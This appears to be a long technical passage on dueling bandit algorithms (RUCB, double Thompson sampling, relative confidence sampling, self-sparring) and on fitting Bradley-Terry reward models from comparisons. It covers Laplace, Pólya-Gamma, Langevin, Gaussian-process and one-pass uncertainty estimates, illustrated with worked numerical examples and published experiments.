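In the table from the RUCB example, A has beaten B in 12 of 20 comparisons, A has beaten C in 15 of 20, and B has beaten C in 11 of 20. At round 61 every upper bound is above 1/2, so all three options are candidates. For A against B, the chance that a draw from Beta(13, 9) is above 1/2 equals the chance of at most 12 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.81. The corresponding chances are 0.99 for A against C and 0.67 for B against C.

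A beats both rivals in 80% of draws, B in 13% and C in 0.4%. The remaining 7% are cycles in which each option beats one other, and the learner picks one of the three at random. Overall, A comes first with probability 0.82, B with probability 0.15 and C with probability 0.03.

Suppose A is chosen first. In the second draw, B's value against A is above 1/2 with probability 0.19 and C's with probability 0.01. If neither is, A's own value of 1/2 is the highest, so the learner compares A with itself about 80% of the time, with B about 19% and with C about 1%. If it compares A with B and A wins, the belief becomes Beta(14, 9), and the chance that a draw has A beating B rises from 0.81 to 0.86. If B wins, that chance falls to 0.74.

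RUCB never compares A with itself at this stage. If the observed win rates are the true probabilities, its expected regret in this round is 0.075, compared with about 0.024 for D-TS. But D-TS compares two different options in only about a third of rounds, so it learns more slowly. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the goal is to minimize cumulative regret, but not when it is to minimize simple regret.

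### Why one draw is not enough

If the learner reused the first draw in step 4, any option that beat all its rivals in that draw would be paired with itself, because the rivals' values against it would all be below 1/2 and its own value would be the highest. In the example, this would happen in 93% of rounds, and the learner would gather information only in the other rounds, when the draw contains a cycle. With two options there are no cycles, so the learner would never compare them.

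Because the second draw is independent, an option that comes first by luck needs a second lucky draw to be paired with itself. B comes first in 15% of rounds. In those rounds, it is paired with itself only 13% of the time, or in about 2% of all rounds, and with A most of the other times. A is paired with itself more often because its record against B and C is good, and increasingly so as evidence for A accumulates.

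### Why D-TS excludes some options

Without steps 2 and 5, the learner could spend a very long time on the wrong comparisons. Wu and Liu illustrate this with the preferences described earlier, in which option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501 and option 2 always beats every option except option 1.

In the five-option version, suppose the learner has seen option 2 beat options 3 to 5 decisively, and a draw is equally likely to favour either side in the close pairs. Option 2 gets three votes in every draw and a fourth in half of them. Option 1 must win several of its close pairs to match that. Option 2 comes first in about 77% of rounds and option 1 in about 15%, even though option 1 is the Condorcet winner.

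Step 2 eventually corrects this. When option 2 comes first, the learner often compares it with option 1, and after enough of these comparisons the upper bound on option 2's probability of beating option 1 falls below 1/2. Option 2 can then beat at most three rivals, while option 1 could still beat four, so option 2 is no longer a candidate. With a margin of 0.001 and α = 0.51, however, this takes more than 8 million comparisons of the two, so in this extreme case the exclusion helps the proof more than it helps in practice. Wu and Liu also tested a milder version, in which option 1 wins with probability 0.55 and option 2 beats the others with probability 0.95. There the exclusion takes about 2,800 comparisons at round one million, and D-TS had lower regret than a version without exclusions.

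Step 5 matters when no Condorcet winner exists. In one of the paper's six-option matrices, option 1 is the Copeland winner because it beats four rivals, but option 2 beats it with probability 0.95. Without step 5, whenever option 1 was chosen first, option 2 would have the highest value in the second draw. The learner would keep comparing the two even after the result was clear and would never settle on option 1, so regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At round 10,000, step 5 excludes option 2 as a challenger to option 1 once they have been compared about 23 times, if option 2 has won 95% of those comparisons.

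The upper-bound exclusion seldom has any effect on most practical data. For example, if A has won 75 of 100 comparisons with C by round 1,000, step 2 excludes C, but even without that step, a posterior sample would have C beating A only about once in five million rounds. Wu and Liu add that step 5 is unnecessary if a Condorcet winner exists, since nothing beats it.

### The regret bounds

For any matrix in which no two options are exactly tied, Wu and Liu proved that the regret of D-TS after T rounds, by their measure based on the share of rivals beaten, is at most a constant plus ln T times the sum, over all pairs in which j beats i, of

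4α / Δ² + (1 + ε) / d(p(i,j), 1/2).

Here Δ is the margin by which j beats i, d is the divergence used in the lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues, and ε is any positive number, though a smaller ε makes the constant larger. The first term covers rounds in which i is chosen first and j is the challenger, which stop once the lower confidence bound shows that j is better. The second covers the reverse order, which becomes rare because posterior samples of i's chance of beating j are seldom above 1/2. For a pair with p = 0.6 and α = 0.51, the terms are about 204 and 50, so most of the bound comes from the confidence interval rather than the sampling.

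The proof also has to show that the learner doesn't keep comparing a losing option with itself. Suppose the learner picks i first and some better option k is still eligible as challenger. Let q be the chance that k's draw against i is above 1/2. Then the chance that the learner compares i with itself is at most (1 − q)/q times the chance that it compares i with k. Each comparison of i with k tends to push q towards 1, so the expected number of times the learner compares i with itself stays below a constant however large T is.

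The sum runs over all pairs, which gives a bound of O(K² log T). If a Condorcet winner exists, and each losing option has a single opponent that beats it more often than any other does, Wu and Liu improve this to O(K log T + K² log log T) with a three-stage argument called *back-substitution*.

1. The first bound implies that a losing option i comes first in at most about K log T of the T rounds.
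2. Those rounds are like an ordinary bandit problem, in which the learner chooses a challenger and the payoff is a win over i. In N such rounds, Thompson sampling chooses any challenger other than i's strongest opponent only about log N times.
3. Substituting K log T for N gives log(K log T) = log log T + log K.

The second stage works because the draws depend only on the win counts. RUCB's bonus grows with ln t even in rounds that don't include i, so the same argument would not apply to RUCB.

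For T equal to one million, ln T is 13.8 and ln ln T is 2.6. With 16 options, K² ln T is about 3,500, while K ln T + K² ln ln T is about 900. These figures omit constants, and the full bound also has a term that grows with K³ but not with T. For 200 options that term is on the order of 8 million, so the improvement helps only in extremely long runs. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a later algorithm for matrices with a Condorcet winner. Its bound avoids both the quadratic growth in K and the inverse square of the smallest margin.

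### Experiments on Microsoft's ranking data

Wu and Liu's main experiment used two five-option matrices that Zoghi and colleagues had derived from Microsoft's web-search ranking data. In the first, option 1 beats the others with probabilities of 0.535, 0.613, 0.757 and 0.765. In the second, options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and each beats options 4 and 5, so there are three Copeland winners. All the probabilities in the second matrix lie between 0.46 and 0.54. Wu and Liu simulated 500 runs of each algorithm and shuffled the options each time so that no algorithm could benefit from their order.

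"Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits" compares D-TS and D-TS+, a variant that breaks ties differently, with Beat the Mean, SAVAGE, RUCB, Relative Confidence Sampling, CCB, Scalable Copeland Bandits and RMED1. It also includes Sparring, which sets two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other, and ECW-RMED, a faster approximation of CW-RMED by Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa.

On the matrix with a Condorcet winner, D-TS and D-TS+ had almost identical regret, much lower than that of any other algorithm, including RMED1, which has the best possible growth rate in such problems. In the long run, the regret of D-TS grew at about the same rate as that of RMED1, but it reached that rate sooner. Wu and Liu's explanation is that early results are often misleading, and RMED1 can then spend many rounds on the wrong options. Under sampling, the best option always has some chance of being selected,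 so the learner recovers sooner.

On the matrix without a Condorcet winner, D-TS+ had less than 10% of CCB's regret. ECW-RMED did worse than D-TS+ but better than plain D-TS. After a million rounds, the standard deviation of ECW-RMED's regret was almost 200% of its mean, compared with 13% for D-TS+. Regret is never negative here, so a standard deviation that large means a minority of runs went very badly. An engineer who runs the algorithm once would care about this variation as much as the average.

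The advantage did not hold on the matrix with the 0.55 winner and the crushing rival. SAVAGE had the lowest regret there, because comparing the weak options with that rival eliminates them quickly. For the sets of 16 and 32 rankers, Wu and Liu removed options whose win probability against another was within 0.003 of one half, so those tests show little about near-ties.

### Breaking ties between winners

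Plain D-TS performed worse than ECW-RMED on the second matrix because it breaks ties at random. It keeps alternating between the three Copeland winners and has to distinguish each of them from the losing options, so its regret grows with the number of winners.

D-TS+ changes only the tie-breaking in step 3. It uses the values from the first draw to estimate how much regret each tied option would cause if the learner compared it with all its rivals. For each rival, the estimate multiplies two quantities:

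- the regret of one comparison, which is the highest share of rivals that any option beats in the draw, minus the average share of the two options compared
- the number of comparisons needed to tell which of the two is better, which is proportional to 1/d(θ, 1/2).

The learner adds up the products and picks the tied option with the smallest total. Suppose the draw matches the second matrix exactly. Options 1, 2 and 3 each beat three of their four rivals, so comparing them with one another adds no regret. Comparing any of them with option 4 adds 0.25, and with option 5 it adds 0.375. Option 3 beats option 4 with probability only 0.504, which takes many comparisons to confirm, while option 2 beats options 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.530 and 0.539. The totals are about 730 for option 1, 260 for option 2 and 9,100 for option 3, so the learner picks option 2.

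Wu and Liu conjecture that D-TS+ tends to settle on one winner. If so, its regret bound would not need to depend on the number of winners. Its tie-breaking rule helps little when confirming each winner incurs the same regret. On a nine-option cyclic matrix with identical winners, both D-TS and D-TS+ had more regret than ECW-RMED. Random tie-breaking can also be an advantage in applications such as restaurant recommendations, Wu and Liu's example, where users may not want the same winner every time.

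### Relative Confidence Sampling

Relative Confidence Sampling (RCS), from *Relative confidence sampling for efficient on-line ranker evaluation* (2014), uses random draws to choose only one of the two options in a duel, the champion. It draws a value for every pair, as D-TS does, and picks the option that beats all others in the draw. If no option does, it picks the one that has been champion least often. The challenger is the option with the highest upper bound against the champion, as in RUCB.

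In the three-option example, A is the clear champion in 80% of draws. B is always the challenger in those draws because its interval against A is wide, with an upper bound of 0.72. The expected regret for the round is about 0.05, between the figures for RUCB and D-TS.

In his thesis, Zoghi (2017) tested RCS and RUCB on sets of ten rankers from one Microsoft and two Yahoo datasets, with 90 runs of 50,000 rounds each. RCS had about a third less regret than RUCB. When he set α to 0.1, below the 0.5 that RUCB's proof requires, two of RUCB's 30 runs never settled on the best option, and its average regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. RCS's regret almost doubled compared with its usual setting, but its growth slowed over time. The draws for the champion don't depend on α, so RCS kept exploring even when its intervals were too narrow.

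None of these works proves a regret bound for RCS, though Zoghi suspects that one like RUCB's holds. Wu and Liu say RCS has higher regret than D-TS partly because its champion must beat every other option. If the best of 16 options beats each rival in 95% of draws, it beats all 15 at once in only 46%, but majority voting still usually puts it first.

### Self-sparring

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, keep one belief per option instead of one per pair, so 500 options require 500 beliefs rather than 124,750. Their algorithm, self-sparring, counts each option's wins and losses against all opponents. It draws a value for every option from Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1) and picks the highest, then repeats this with new draws to pick the second option. After the duel, it adds a win to the winner's record and a loss to the loser's.

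In the example, A has won 27 of its 40 comparisons, B 19 and C 14. A has the highest draw about 96% of the time, so the learner compares A with itself in about 93% of rounds, versus 65% under D-TS. The rate is higher because A's wins over C also raise its chance of having a higher draw than B. Those wins are useful evidence about A and B if the options have a consistent order, but they can mislead the learner otherwise.

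The opponents also change as the algorithm learns. Early on, an option's win rate reflects its results against a mix of opponents. Later, most comparisons are against the best option, so each option's win rate approaches its chance of beating the best one. Comparing the best option with itself adds a win and a loss to its record, so its win rate moves towards one half, while the other options' win rates fall below one half.

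Sui and colleagues proved that this works under an assumption they call approximate linearity. Write m(i,j) for p(i,j) − 1/2. Whenever i is better than j and j is better than k, the assumption requires

m(i,k) − m(j,k) ≥ γ m(i,j)

for some constant γ > 0. In other words, the better of two options must also do better against a weaker third. The three answers with Bradley-Terry rewards 2, 1 and 0 satisfy this with γ = 0.65. The near-tied winner violates it, because option 1 beats option 3 by 0.001 and option 2 beats it by 0.5. When the assumption holds, regret grows like K ln T divided by the margin between the two best options, but only after an initial period whose length the proof doesn't specify.

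In simulations with 16 options and 20,000 rounds, Sui and colleagues found that D-TS usually had the lowest average regret, but results varied so much between runs that they considered it comparable to self-sparring. They had tuned both algorithms by multiplying each result by a constant before adding it to the counts, using 2.5 for D-TS and 3.5 for self-sparring. With a factor of 2.5, A's 12 wins in 20 would count as 30 in 50, and the chance that a draw has A beating B would rise from 0.81 to 0.92. The experiment therefore tested versions that explore less than the standard ones. Self-sparring's clearer advantage is that it can easily be extended to show more than two options at once, by making more draws.

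### When to sample and when to use optimism

Sampling is usually the better choice when users see every comparison and the number of rounds is moderate. RUCB keeps testing an option until a wide confidence interval rules it out, while D-TS tests it less often as soon as its record looks poor. Wu and Liu also found D-TS less sensitive than ECW-RMED to delayed feedback. They expect sampling to work better when preferences drift slowly, but they only tested fixed preferences.

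If only the final choice matters, sampling needs an adjustment. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, use D-TS to find the best instruction for a language model, with a language model as the judge. Each judgment costs money, so they never pair an instruction with itself. Under that rule, A in the three-option example would face B about 84% of the time and C the rest. They tested 50 instructions on four types of question from a public dataset, with 50 duels per round and 30 runs. D-TS's top-ranked instructions scored higher and improved faster than those from RUCB or random pairing. The same language model judged the duels and gave the final scores, but it also saw reference answers when scoring.

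Optimistic methods are better when someone needs a reason for dropping an option. An upper bound below one half gives a reason based on the evidence, and the bound holds with a known probability if α is large enough. A random draw from the posterior doesn't provide this, and even D-TS relies on bounds for its guarantees. RMED1 is also attractive for very long runs on a matrix known to have a Condorcet winner, because its regret grows at the optimal rate.

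Long lists are difficult for sampling too, because D-TS draws a value for every pair in every round. *MergeDTS* (Li, Markov and colleagues, 2020) divides the options into small batches and compares only options in the same batch. As *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) explains, it first picks the option that beats the most others in a draw, then picks that option's weakest competitor, which it can eliminate soonest. When only one option remains in a batch, the algorithm merges that batch with another. The regret bound grows with K log T divided by the square of the smallest margin. It holds only if there is a Condorcet winner and at most a third of the options are "uninformative", meaning that they beat no other option. In tests on large sets of search rankers with a Condorcet winner, Li and colleagues found that MergeDTS outperformed the best existing dueling bandit algorithms.

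## Fitting a reward function to comparisons and computing its uncertainty

A win table helps only when the same options are compared repeatedly. If a language model writes five new answers to a new prompt, none of them has been compared before. RUCB then gives every pair the same upper bound, and double Thompson sampling draws from ten flat distributions, one for each pair, so both choose at random even after thousands of comparisons on other prompts. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) raises this objection to double Thompson sampling and self-sparring.

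### A reward that is linear in features

To apply old evidence to new options, the learner describes each option by d numbers, its *features*, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x,a) = θᵀφ(x,a) = θ₁φ₁(x,a) + … + θ_d φ_d(x,a).

Here x is the context, a is the option, φ(x,a) is the list of features and θ is the list of unknown weights. The learner estimates the d weights in θ instead of a separate probability for every pair.

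Suppose the first feature is 1 if an answer cites a source, and the second is 1 if it gives an example. Answer A has only a source, B has only an example, C has neither and D has both. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, D's reward is 1.3 above C's, and D beats C with probability σ(1.3) = 0.79. The learner can estimate this probability from comparisons of A with C and B with C, without any comparisons involving D. The prediction is wrong if the features interact, for example because an answer with both is too long, and more comparisons of A, B and C would not reveal the mistake.

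With language models, the features usually come from the model itself. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gives 4,096 features per answer, and treats θ as the weights of a new final layer. Because the features stay fixed, this approach leaves out any uncertainty about whether they are the right ones. Methods for neural reward models are meant to include that uncertainty.

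Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option wins with probability σ(zᵀθ), where z = φ(x, first option) − φ(x, second option) is the difference between the two feature lists. A feature that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels, as does a constant added to every reward. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner incurs regret for each option it shows but gets information only about the difference between them.

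### The loss, its gradient and its Hessian

Let y be 1 if the first option wins and 0 if it loses. The logistic loss of one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed result:

ℓ(θ) = −y ln σ(zᵀθ) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(zᵀθ)).

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is also the standard loss for training neural reward models on comparisons.

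To differentiate it, write u = zᵀθ and use the fact that the slope of the logistic function is σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). If the first option wins, the derivative of −ln σ(u) is σ(u) − 1. If it loses, the derivative of −ln(1 − σ(u)) is σ(u). Both equal σ(u) − y, so by the chain rule

gradient = (σ(zᵀθ) − y) z,

Hessian = σ′(zᵀθ) z zᵀ.

The gradient is the prediction error times the feature difference, so a surprising result moves the weights more than an expected one. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It does not contain y, so at given weights the curvature a comparison adds depends on the pair chosen and not on which item wins. Rules for choosing pairs use this property.

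The learner sums the losses of all comparisons and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, an option that has won every comparison would get an infinite reward. The total has gradient g = Σ(σ(zᵀθ) − y)z + λθ and Hessian H = Σσ′(zᵀθ)zzᵀ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Because H is always positive definite, the total has a single minimum. Newton's method finds it as follows.

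1. Start from θ = 0 or from the previous fit.
2. Compute g and H at the current weights.
3. Replace θ with θ − H⁻¹g.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing, with shorter steps if the loss rises.

Suppose the only unknown is the reward difference D between two answers, and the learner gives it a standard normal prior, which corresponds to λ = 1. After one win, the gradient at D = 0 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the Hessian is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the first Newton step moves the estimate to 0.5/1.25 = 0.400. The second moves it to 0.401, where it stays.

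### One matrix for optimism and for sampling

Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, with H computed there. Optimistic methods use H to define a *confidence ellipsoid*, the set of all θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ γ.

The constant γ has to be large enough for the set to contain the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many informative comparisons. Within it, the reward difference for a pair with feature difference z ranges over

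zᵀθ̂ ± √γ × s(z), where s(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For posterior sampling, the learner can use the *Laplace approximation*, a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The reward difference for the same pair then has mean zᵀθ̂ and standard deviation s(z). Both methods therefore measure uncertainty by s(z), but the optimistic method multiplies it by √γ.

In the one-dimensional example, H after one win is 1 + σ′(0.401) = 1.24, so the variance is 1/1.24 = 0.81. After a second win, the estimate is about 0.67 and the variance is 0.69. If the second comparison is a loss instead, the estimate returns to zero and the variance is 0.67. The table compares the approximation with the exact posterior, which can be computed numerically in one dimension.

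| Wins without a loss | Exact mean | Exact variance | Laplace mean | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 0.44 | 1.63 | 0.42 |

The exact posterior is skewed towards large differences, because a run of wins rules out negative values but does little to limit how large a positive value might be. The normal approximation is symmetric, so it misses this skew and is slightly too low and too narrow.

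With several features, H also shows how evidence carries over to new pairs. Suppose the data contain 20 comparisons of A with C and 4 of B with C, each pair splits its wins evenly, and λ = 1. Every fitted difference is then zero and every slope is 0.25, so H has 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 and 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviation s(z) is 0.41 for A against C and 0.71 for B against C. For A against B, which have never been compared, it is √(1/6 + 1/2) = 0.82. The new answer D differs from B only in having a source, and A differs from C in the same way, so the standard deviation for D against B is also 0.41.

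### Why lopsided comparisons tell little

The slope σ′ determines how much a comparison adds to H. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) writes it as

σ′(u) = 1 / (2 + e^u + e^(−u)),

which is largest at u = 0 and falls as the options move apart. The slope is 0.25 for options with equal rewards, about 0.0067 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10. One comparison between equals therefore adds as much curvature as 38 comparisons at a difference of 5, or 5,500 at a difference of 10.

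At a difference of 5, the better option wins 99.3% of comparisons, and at 6 it wins 99.8%. The probability of 100 straight wins is 0.51 at a difference of 5 and 0.78 at 6, so even that many wins hardly distinguishes the two differences.

The *curvature constant* κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all the pairs and weights that the learner's assumptions allow. If reward differences can reach 5, κ is about 150, and if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000. Li, Qian and colleagues give the general bound κ ≤ 2 + e^(2BL) + e^(−2BL), where L is the maximum length of a feature list and B is the maximum length of the weights, with length meaning the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Guarantees for training a policy can also depend exponentially on the reward range. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to avoid this dependence.

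### How the curvature constant widens confidence sets

Early confidence sets for logistic models assumed that every comparison had the smallest possible slope, 1/κ. They measured distance with the matrix V = Σzzᵀ plus a penalty term, which ignores the slopes, and multiplied the radius by κ to compensate. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, showed that this makes the sets larger than necessary. They studied an ordinary bandit in which each option gives a payoff of 1 or 0, but the same likelihood applies to comparisons if z replaces the option's features.

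A result that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which equals the slope σ′ of the logistic curve. Where the curve is flat, each observation therefore adds little curvature but also has little noise. Earlier proofs combined the smallest slope with the largest noise, although the two never occur at the same point. Faury and colleagues proved a concentration inequality that uses the actual variance of each observation, which let them measure distance with H instead of V. Since H is at least V/κ in every direction, the multiplier in terms of V falls from κ to √κ. For reward differences of up to 5, it falls from 150 to about 12, ignoring other constants.

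Ignoring logarithms, their first algorithm, Logistic-UCB-1, has regret of order d√(κT), compared with κd√T for an earlier optimistic method. Their second, Logistic-UCB-2, has regret of order d√T + κd². They give the example of advertisements that users click once in a thousand views, which makes κ about 1,000. Over a million rounds, leaving out d and the logarithms, the older bound is one million, the same as the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The new bounds are about 32,000 and 2,000.

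This improvement depends on measuring regret in probabilities. Mistaking a reward difference of 5 for one of 6 changes the estimated win probability by only 0.004, but the error in the reward is 1. Li, Qian and colleagues measure shortfalls in reward, and their bounds for actively chosen comparisons still contain a factor of √κ, which they believe is necessary in that setting but do not prove. *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) replaces the worst-case slope with the variance of the option whose reward the learner is estimating. It also proves a lower bound for identifying the best option in which κ still appears for some families of problems, so better proofs cannot remove it everywhere.

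Later work removed other factors from the radius. Suppose the weights have length at most S, each z has length at most 1, and the learner has made t comparisons. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) builds its set directly from the loss, and its squared radius grows like S ln(1/δ) + d ln(St/d), where δ is the permitted chance of error. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, removed the S in front of the first term. Their set contains every θ of length at most S whose total loss, without the penalty, exceeds the smallest possible loss by no more than

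β² = ln(1/δ) + d ln(2eS(1 + S/2)t / d),

provided that the second logarithm is at least 1. The set is valid for all rounds simultaneously. They also give an ellipsoid with γ = 2(1 + S)(4S²λ + β²), which is easier to use but wider.

All the constants are explicit, so we can compute the widths for answers A to C, here with S = 2 and δ = 0.05. After the 24 comparisons described earlier, the loss-based set still contains every reward difference between A and C from −2 to 2, the full range the learner assumed at the start. If A and C had been compared 2,000 times, still with an even split, the loss-based set would contain differences up to 0.30 either way, the ellipsoid up to 0.68, and a 95% interval from the Laplace approximation up to 0.09. The first two are wider because, like RUCB's intervals, they must hold in every round.

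Lee and colleagues tested their confidence sets on simulated bandits with two features, 20 options per round and 10,000 rounds. Their loss-based algorithm was among the three with the lowest regret at every value of S from 4 to 10. The ellipsoid version did worse than those three but better than the others. One of the others ended with a much tighter confidence set than the ellipsoid version but had much higher regret, so the width of the final set does not reliably predict regret.

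The worst case may also describe dueling data poorly, because a learner that has narrowed its choice to good options compares answers with similar rewards, where the slope is close to 0.25. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) traces the exponential factor in several dueling-bandit guarantees to worst-case slopes, and describes a 2025 method by Di and colleagues that weights each comparison by its estimated slope. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) improves the regret bound from d√T to √(dT), where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, this is a 64-fold reduction, ignoring constants and logarithms.

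### Pólya-Gamma sampling

When the Laplace approximation isn't accurate enough, a learner can sample from the exact posterior using *Pólya-Gamma Gibbs sampling*, which introduces an auxiliary random number ω for each comparison. Given the values of ω, the posterior over θ is normal. *PG-TS* (Dumitrascu, Feng and Engelhardt, 2018) uses this method for Thompson sampling in bandits with payoffs of 1 or 0. For comparisons with a penalty λ, one sweep of the sampler has two steps.

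1. For every past comparison, draw ω from the Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and zᵀθ, using the current θ.
2. Compute V = (Σωzzᵀ + λI)⁻¹ and m = V Σ(y − ½)z, then draw a new θ from the normal distribution with mean m and covariance V.

After one win in the one-dimensional example, a draw of ω = 0.25 gives a mean of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40 and a variance of 0.80, almost the same as the Laplace approximation. Because ω changes with every sweep, the draws of θ together reproduce the exact mean of 0.41 and variance of 0.83.

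Dumitrascu and colleagues ran 100 sweeps per round, each over all past data. This requires about 100,000 draws of ω at round 1,000 and about 50 million in total over the first 1,000 rounds. They chose 100 by experiment, because there is no simple test of whether the sampler has run long enough. A version with one sweep per round, starting from the previous round's draw, had similar regret in their first simulation. They note that existing regret bounds for Thompson sampling do not apply to their method.

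That simulation had 100 options, ten features and 1,000 rounds. The Pólya-Gamma methods settled on good options, while a version of Laplace sampling often kept choosing poor ones. That version saves computation by updating the weights once per observation and keeping only the diagonal of H, as if the features were independent, so the result is weak evidence against a full refit with the whole matrix. Every feature in the simulation was also centred on −3, so the data mostly gave information about the sum of the weights, which a diagonal matrix cannot represent. This shared value would cancel in a comparison. In a second simulation with features centred on zero, the diagonal version did better early on but still had trouble settling on the best option.

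Comparisons create a similar problem. Suppose A and B have been compared 20 times, each has won 10, and the learner has no other data. Each comparison has z = (1, −1), so H has 6 in both diagonal entries and −5 in both off-diagonal entries. These data provide no information about D against C, where z = (1, 1), and the full matrix correctly leaves the standard deviation at its initial value of 1.41. Keeping only the diagonal gives 0.58, which would discourage the learner from making a comparison it needs.

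### Langevin sampling

*Langevin sampling* needs only gradients. It repeats the step

θ ← θ − εg + √(2ε) × noise,

where ε is a small step size, g is the gradient of the total loss and the noise is a fresh standard normal draw for every weight. Gradient descent would stop at the best fit, but the noise keeps the weights moving around it, so that over many steps they visit values roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Li, Zhao and Gu propose this method for their dueling algorithm, whose posterior contains an extra term that favours exploration.

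Each step takes time proportional to td if it uses all the data, and the method never stores or inverts a d × d matrix. Its accuracy depends on the step size ε. If the posterior is normal with curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(h(1 − εh/2)) instead of 1/h. In the one-win example, where the curvature is 1.24, the variance should be 0.806. A step size of 0.1 gives 0.860, and a step size of 0.01 gives 0.811.

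Sampling with small steps is slow when some directions have much more data than others. With 2,000 comparisons of A with C and 4 of B with C, the curvatures are 501 in A's direction and 2 in B's. The step size must stay below 2/501, or about 0.004, or the sampler diverges. At that size, the sampler needs more than a hundred steps to move away from its starting point in B's direction. A learner that stops earlier gets a sample too close to the previous one and explores less than it should.

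### Gaussian-process preference models

A *Gaussian process* removes the need to choose a short list of features. It gives the rewards of any set of options a joint normal distribution, with covariances from a similarity function called a kernel. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced a preference model of this kind in 2005. They used the normal distribution function instead of the similarly shaped logistic function, and computed the posterior with a Laplace approximation. The linear model with a normal prior is the special case in which the kernel is φ(a)ᵀφ(b)/λ.

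Suppose answers A and B have independent rewards, each with variance 1. A third answer, E, has not been compared with anything, and its reward has covariance 0.8 with A's and zero with B's. The difference between A's and B's rewards initially has variance 2. After A beats B once, the logistic fit estimates that difference as 0.67, with A at 0.34 and B at −0.34. E's estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.27 because its reward is correlated with A's.

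*Expectation propagation* is an alternative to the Laplace approximation. It replaces each comparison's likelihood with a normal curve, then adjusts each curve in turn so that the posterior mean and variance match those obtained with that comparison's true likelihood. With a single comparison, it gives the exact mean and variance, 0.41 and 0.83 in the earlier example. With many comparisons, it is approximate but usually more accurate than Laplace, though it requires repeated passes over the comparisons and may fail to converge.

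With either method, the standard computation takes time proportional to n³ for n distinct options and stores an n × n matrix. Each iteration takes about a billion operations for a thousand answers and a trillion for ten thousand. At ten thousand answers, the matrix takes up 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. The kernel also has to reflect what raters care about. If it gives two answers a high similarity but only one contains a serious error, a win for the better answer wrongly raises the estimated reward of the flawed one.

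### One-pass updates

A learner that refits to all past data after every comparison takes total time that grows like T² log T over T rounds. One-pass methods use each comparison once and then discard it. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) summarizes past data with a current estimate and a curvature matrix. For each new observation, it minimizes the new loss plus a penalty for moving away from that estimate. The minimizer has no exact formula, and computing it takes time that grows with log t in round t. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) credits a 2023 method by Zhang and Sugiyama with reducing this time to a constant, though with slightly higher regret, and presents a constant-time method for a wider class of models. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) interprets a constant-time method of this type as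 an online Newton step that looks ahead to the next estimate.

Li, Qian and colleagues applied the idea to reward models. Their update is a form of *online mirror descent*, which uses the newest gradient but measures distance with a matrix that reflects past data. With step size η, the update works as follows.

1. Compute the new comparison's gradient g and slope σ′(zᵀθ) at the current weights.
2. Form a temporary matrix M = H + ησ′(zᵀθ)zzᵀ.
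3. Replace θ with θ − ηM⁻¹g, and move it to the nearest allowed value if it is too long.
4. Compute the slope again at the new weights, add σ′(zᵀθ)zzᵀ to H, and discard the comparison.

In the one-dimensional example with η = 1, the one-pass estimate is 0.40 with variance 0.81 after one win, and 0.67 with variance 0.68 after two. A full refit gives nearly the same values. After ten straight wins, the one-pass estimate is 1.57 with variance 0.35, whereas a refit gives 1.63 with variance 0.42. The one-pass variance is too small because the early comparisons were added to H when the estimated difference was near zero and the slope was high. A refit would lower their contribution, but the one-pass learner does not store past comparisons.

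The proof of Li, Qian and colleagues allows for this by using a large starting matrix. With 4,096 features and both maximum lengths equal to 1, their formula sets λ to about 1.1 million, while each comparison adds at most 1 to H in any direction. Outweighing the starting value in one direction would take more than a million comparisons, so the bound has little relevance to runs of ordinary size.

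They tested the one-pass method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with pairs of answers and preference labels. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and approximated the matrix calculations to avoid storing all 16.8 million entries. Each method chose 6,400 comparisons for training. With actively chosen comparisons, the one-pass method predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 69.8% for conventional training, and was about three times faster, taking 1,489 seconds instead of 4,982. With random comparisons, it was slightly less accurate, at 69.0% compared with 69.5%. The accuracies are close in both cases, given standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points over five runs.

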